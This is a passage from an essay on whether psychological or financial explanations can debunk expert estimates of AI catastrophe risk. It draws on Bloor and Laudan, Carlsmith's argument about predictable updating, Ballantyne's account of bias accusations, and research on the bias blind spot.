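Examining the arguments also doesn't guarantee agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, the concerned experts and the sceptics spent eight weeks examining them and ended almost as far apart as they began. Readers who work through the same material will use their own judgement where the two groups disagreed, and their temperaments may influence that judgement too.

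An official who has to set a budget next month may not be able to check the arguments. If he ignores both sides' testimony, he is left with his earlier opinion, which might have come from a film or a friend. Testimony from people with known biases is probably more useful to him than no testimony.

### Does psychology debunk everyone?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. If a psychological cause were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit high, low and moderate estimates of AI risk, as well as the critic's own belief that doomers are anxious. Lewis made much the same point about Freudians and Marxists, whose accusations also applied to their own beliefs.

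The symmetry argument refutes the claim that any belief with a psychological cause is suspect, but not the debunking arguments examined earlier, which also assume that the cause does not respond to the truth. For example, beliefs based on sight all have causes in the eye and brain, and we don't trust them less for that, but we stop trusting someone's report of a color when we learn they were wearing tinted glasses.

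Sociologists and philosophers of science had a related dispute in the 1970s. Historians had often explained successful theories by the evidence for them, and discarded theories by religion, politics or vanity. The sociologist David Bloor objected to this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His "strong programme" for studying science included a rule, also called symmetry, that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended a version of the older practice in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He held that if a belief was reasonable given the thinker's evidence, her reasons explain it, and we should look for social or psychological causes only when her reasons can't. Because Laudan distinguished rational from irrational beliefs rather than true from false ones, a scientist misled by good evidence would need no special explanation.

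Suppose two pupils add up the same column of figures and only one gets it right. On Laudan's view, that pupil got the right answer because she added correctly, and we need to ask about tiredness or boredom only to explain the other pupil's mistake. Bloor would say that the first pupil's success had causes too, since somebody taught her the rules and she had some motive to concentrate.

Like Lewis's rule, Laudan's is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because we would first have to know who is being reasonable, which is what people disagree about. The doomer will say that her view follows from the evidence and that only the optimist's needs a psychological explanation, and the optimist will say the reverse. Under Bloor's rule, a researcher can start without taking sides, for instance by giving both groups the same personality questionnaire.

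But Bloor's rule is about how to explain beliefs, and it doesn't imply that the beliefs are equally good. Bloor denied that a belief must be mistaken because it has social causes. Another of his rules was that the programme must apply to sociology itself, so the opposite view would have undermined his own work. The same type of cause can produce good judgement in one person and bad judgement in another, as training does in astronomers and astrologers. Laudan was also right that reasons are sometimes enough to explain a belief. If an engineer thinks a bridge is unsafe because she has read the inspection report, her childhood will probably add little to the explanation.

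### Reasons to treat the two sides differently

Two groups can be biased to different degrees. An optimist could resist the symmetry argument by trying to show that doomers' bias is larger or better measured than his own, and a doomer could try to show that optimists' bias is tied to money.

A difference in the size of the two effects would matter most. But nobody has measured such a difference for lasting dispositions, and in Johnson and Tversky's experiment, happy and sad stories had about equally strong effects.

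Psychologists have studied anxiety and fear more than cheerfulness, but this doesn't show that anxiety is the more serious bias. The research could even make an anxious expert's estimate of AI risk more useful than a cheerful colleague's. If researchers established how much anxiety raises such estimates, a listener could correct for it, but he would have no similar correction for cheerfulness.

Financial interests are the strongest reason for treating people differently. Few of us would give a manufacturer's own drug trial the same weight as an independent laboratory's. People may also be poor judges of how such interests affect them. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, cite research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected other doctors' judgement but not their own. An employee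 of an AI company who sincerely denies that his shares affect his view of the risk may be in the same position.

Both camps can have financial motives. Far more money depends on building AI than on stopping it, which suggests that optimists have more to gain. But a stake in the industry can explain a high estimate of the risk as well as a low one, and organisations that warn of catastrophe also need donors. The existing evidence about money and optimism is too limited to show that optimists as a group are more compromised.

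### Low estimates and foreseeable worry

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay by Joe Carlsmith, offers an explanation of low estimates that doesn't start by assuming that they are wrong. Carlsmith noticed that whenever an impressive new model came out, many people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected it, they could have worried earlier.

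Carlsmith thinks our gut feelings don't respond properly to dangers that are still abstract. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later the arguments convinced him, but he still couldn't picture the danger. He once asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives". He compares people like himself to recruits who agree, as they leave for war, that the trenches will be terrible, but don't feel it until they are there.

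His argument rests on a rule of probability. If your beliefs are consistent, your present estimate equals the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". Suppose he would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. His estimate should already have been 42%:

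0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But while the model is far away, he may guess that a scary one would move him only to 20%. He then says 18%, and when the model arrives he is alarmed and says 50%. In principle, a bookmaker could exploit this. Our man would agree in advance that, if the model was scary, he would sell for $30 a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe. When the time came, he would think the ticket was worth $50. (Nobody explains how the winner would collect.)

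The rule also limits the probability anyone can give to becoming much more worried. Suppose your estimate is *p*, and you think there is a probability *q* that it will rise to *x* times *p*. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be *q* × *xp*. This can't exceed *p*, so *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. Someone at 1% can therefore give at most a one-in-ten chance to ever reaching 10%. Similarly, a doomer who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a one-in-a-hundred chance to ever falling to 99%.

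Someone can expect to become more worried without being inconsistent. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Most likely you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%. That rise is predictable, but a 20% chance of dropping to zero balances it. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive, and likely to be harmless, can reasonably expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches, but not to go from 8% to 50%.

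Carlsmith found the inconsistency in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of less than 8% if it did. When he imagined facing billions of machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more frightened than that figure implied, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

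An inconsistency doesn't show which estimate is wrong. A man who is afraid of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he has boarded, but he shouldn't raise his estimate beforehand. Carlsmith discusses this case and admits that it is a matter of judgement. He trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then, and he would also defer to a future self who was less afraid. A critic could reply that a person watching an uncanny demonstration of a new model is more like the nervous passenger.

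Even so, this explanation has an advantage over Valentine's trauma theory, because Carlsmith looks for a conflict among a person's own beliefs before using psychology to explain it. An optimist can check whether he has such a conflict by writing down how worried he expects to be about the next few models. If he expects to be no more worried on average than he is now, Carlsmith has found nothing wrong with the optimist's estimate.

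### Four ways to call an opponent biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what would entitle us to accuse someone of bias. He treats bias as a disposition to judge some question inaccurately or unreasonably, so a biased person can still be right. He considers four strategies for showing that someone who disagrees with us is biased.

He calls the worst one dogmatic dismissal. We have reasons to think we are right, so we infer that our opponent is wrong. Since she is intelligent and well informed and hasn't made a careless slip, we conclude that she must be biased. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone else, even someone who knows far more. An optimist does this if he thinks the risk is tiny, hears a clever colleague put it at 40%, and concludes that anxiety must be distorting her judgement.

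Another strategy is to point out that someone has failed to respond to compelling evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society have apparently seen the photographs from space and know the arguments, and bias is a fair explanation of why these don't persuade them. But this works only when the evidence would persuade any reasonable person, and neither side has evidence that strong about AI catastrophe.

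A more widely useful strategy is to identify a biasing factor. Ballantyne takes an example from Christensen. At a school music contest, you are sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because parents tend to favour their children. This reason doesn't rely on your own view of the performances, so it satisfies the independence requirement.

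Ballantyne then supposes that Aksel's father judges such contests professionally and has been specially trained to avoid bias towards his own students. You can no longer conclude that he is biased just because he is Aksel's father. So an accuser needs reason to believe that a factor tends to bias judgements of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing offsets it. Ballantyne suggests that the accuser must also have searched properly for offsetting factors, because someone who has never looked for any can easily be unaware of them.

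"She's anxious" rarely meets this standard. It isn't yet clear whether lasting anxiety biases experts' estimates. The accuser may also be wrong about her temperament, because people tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. A researcher who sounds desperate in an interview may have just seen some bad test results. Nor can the accuser assume, without asking, that she has taken no precautions. She may have had sceptics check her work, or lowered her first estimate because she knows she worries too much.

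The last strategy is to argue from one's own impartiality. If I have good reason to think I'm not biased, and one of us must be, then I can conclude that you are. Ballantyne finds a version of this in the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who says he knows himself better than many of his colleagues do, and admits he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". The weak point is the claim to be impartial, which psychologists have found people make too readily.

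An accusation can also apply to the person making it. Suppose an optimist says that doomers are unreliable because they spend their days with people who agree with them. If he works at a company where nearly everyone is an optimist, the same factor affects him. The accusation may still be true of the doomers, but he can't use it to dismiss their disagreement and stay as confident as before, because his own opinion needs the same discount. The reply "you too" is correct to that extent, though it doesn't clear the doomers. An accusation of anxiety wouldn't apply to a calm accuser in this way, but a different accusation might.

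Ballantyne concludes that we can dismiss our opponents as biased less often than we would like, and should therefore hold many controversial beliefs less confidently. In the dispute about AI, the most confident people are those who put the chance of doom near 0% or near 100%, so becoming less confident doesn't always mean becoming less worried. An optimist at 0.1% who followed this advice would probably raise his estimate.

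### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), which reported several small studies of it. In one, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. The descriptions used "tendency" or "effect" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

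Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85, a smaller gap than before. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other people there.

In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought it would rate them less favourably, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

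In the third study, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student who had "done well" thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from the students who had "succeeded", who thought their partners were complaining about the test because they had done badly.

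In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler suspected that people see more bias in others than in themselves because they look for their own bias by introspection, which seldom reveals it, and for other people's by watching what they do. In one of the experiments, described in Pronin's chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), every participant heard that they had done badly on the same bogus test, then thought aloud about whether the test was any good. Observers saw each test-taker's score and verdict on the test. The harsher the verdict, the more biased the observers thought the test-taker was, with a correlation of 0.48. Among the test-takers, the correlation between harshness and admitted bias was only 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. Half the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, but this did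 not change how biased they thought the test-taker was.

People even seem to mean different things by bias when they judge themselves and when they judge others. Pronin and Kugler asked what it would mean to be biased after a roulette wheel had landed on red four times in a row. Participants could choose a thought, that black must be due, or an action, placing an unusually large bet on black. When the question was about themselves, 68% chose the thought, but only 42% did so when it was about someone called Linda. Teaching people about the limits of introspection may also remove the blind spot, at least briefly. Students who had read something unrelated rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, but students who had just read an article about how little introspection reveals did not.

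These are small samples, mostly of students at elite universities, but the basic finding has held up. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated parts of the 2002 work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. In the largest sample, only 18% of 621 Americans admitted that they might have overrated themselves. The original Stanford students had seen themselves as no less prone than their classmates to visible failings such as procrastination, which supported the idea that the blind spot applies only to flaws that people can't detect by introspection. But participants in the larger samples rated themselves better on these failings too, though by a smaller margin.

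The cause of the blind spot is less certain than its existence. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but they think the wording of the questions may produce much of it. Participants read that people in general show a particular bias, then rate how much they and the average person show it. Anyone who believes the description will give the average person a high rating, but has less reason to give themselves one. Consistent with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, though this would also happen if people simply knew more about themselves than about an average stranger. Still, if the wording is responsible, the experiments partly measure how people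 answer questionnaires.

Intelligence may not protect people from the bias blind spot. According to Mandel and colleagues, one earlier study found a larger blind spot in people who scored higher on tests of reasoning, although they were generally no less biased on the study's tasks. Another study found no consistent link. AI researchers, who are mostly very good at such tests, shouldn't assume they are exempt.

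None of these experiments was about AI, and they don't show whether doomers or optimists are more biased. They do suggest how honest people on both sides could come to believe that only the other side is biased. When a doomer considers why she holds her view, she finds arguments, but when she considers why an optimist holds his, she notices who employs him. The optimist likewise finds arguments for his own view and notices her fear. Neither can find out who is biased by introspecting more carefully.

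### When an accusation of bias is worth making

Alexander thinks most accusations of bias do more harm than good, partly because people notice biases against their own side and overlook those in its favour. In one study he describes, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side.

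Alexander also finds it hard to say who counts as biased. A teacher arguing against a cut in teachers' pay has more at stake than a plumber who disagrees with her, so one might trust the plumber more. But when Edward I considered expelling the Jews from England, a Jew who objected had more at stake than the king, and it would be perverse to discount the objection for that reason. The person most affected often knows most about the question. Alexander has no principle for telling the two kinds of case apart, and suspects that people choose whichever one suits them. The same ambiguity applies to a researcher at an AI company, who has a financial stake but has also seen models that the public hasn't.

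Finally, accusations of bias usually lead nowhere. If someone asks Alexander whether he holds an opinion only because he grew up in a liberal milieu, he learns nothing new about his background, and the opinion still seems right when he reconsiders it.

He makes exceptions. It is fair to mention a bias if doing so tells people something they didn't know, if someone has measured the bias, or if people could turn to a less biased source. It can also help in a private conversation between friends who trust each other. And people should always examine their own biases, because they are less likely to invent those.

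A doomer might be told, "She says 40% because she's an anxious person," and an optimist, "He says under 1% because he owns shares in an AI company." The accusation against her fails on nearly every count when it is made in public. A stranger may not know that she is anxious, but anyone who follows the debate has already heard that doomers are anxious. Nobody has measured how much anxiety changes experts' estimates. Researchers also haven't identified which experts are calm, let alone shown that calm experts judge the risk better, so we can't turn to a less biased source.

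The accusation against him is more useful. If he hadn't disclosed the shares, listeners learn something new that they can check. They can also look for someone equally expert who owns none. Nobody has measured how much owning shares changes people's estimates, so the accusation doesn't show that his figure is too low, but it does give listeners a reason to ask someone else as well.

This difference depends more on the type of accusation than on which side it targets. "He's a cheerful person" would fail for the same reasons as "she's an anxious person". If she hadn't mentioned her institute, "her institute raises its money by warning of catastrophe" would work about as well as the remark about his shares.

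Either of them could still listen to a trusted friend who raised the subject privately, or consider it alone. Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because communists have treated him badly, so he looks for the best communist books he can find. Each of them could likewise look for the best case for the other side. Because introspection reveals so little, they should also look at their own behaviour. For a few months, each could note which articles about AI they checked for mistakes and which they accepted at once. If the doomer checks only the reassuring articles, or the optimist only the alarming ones, that is evidence of bias.
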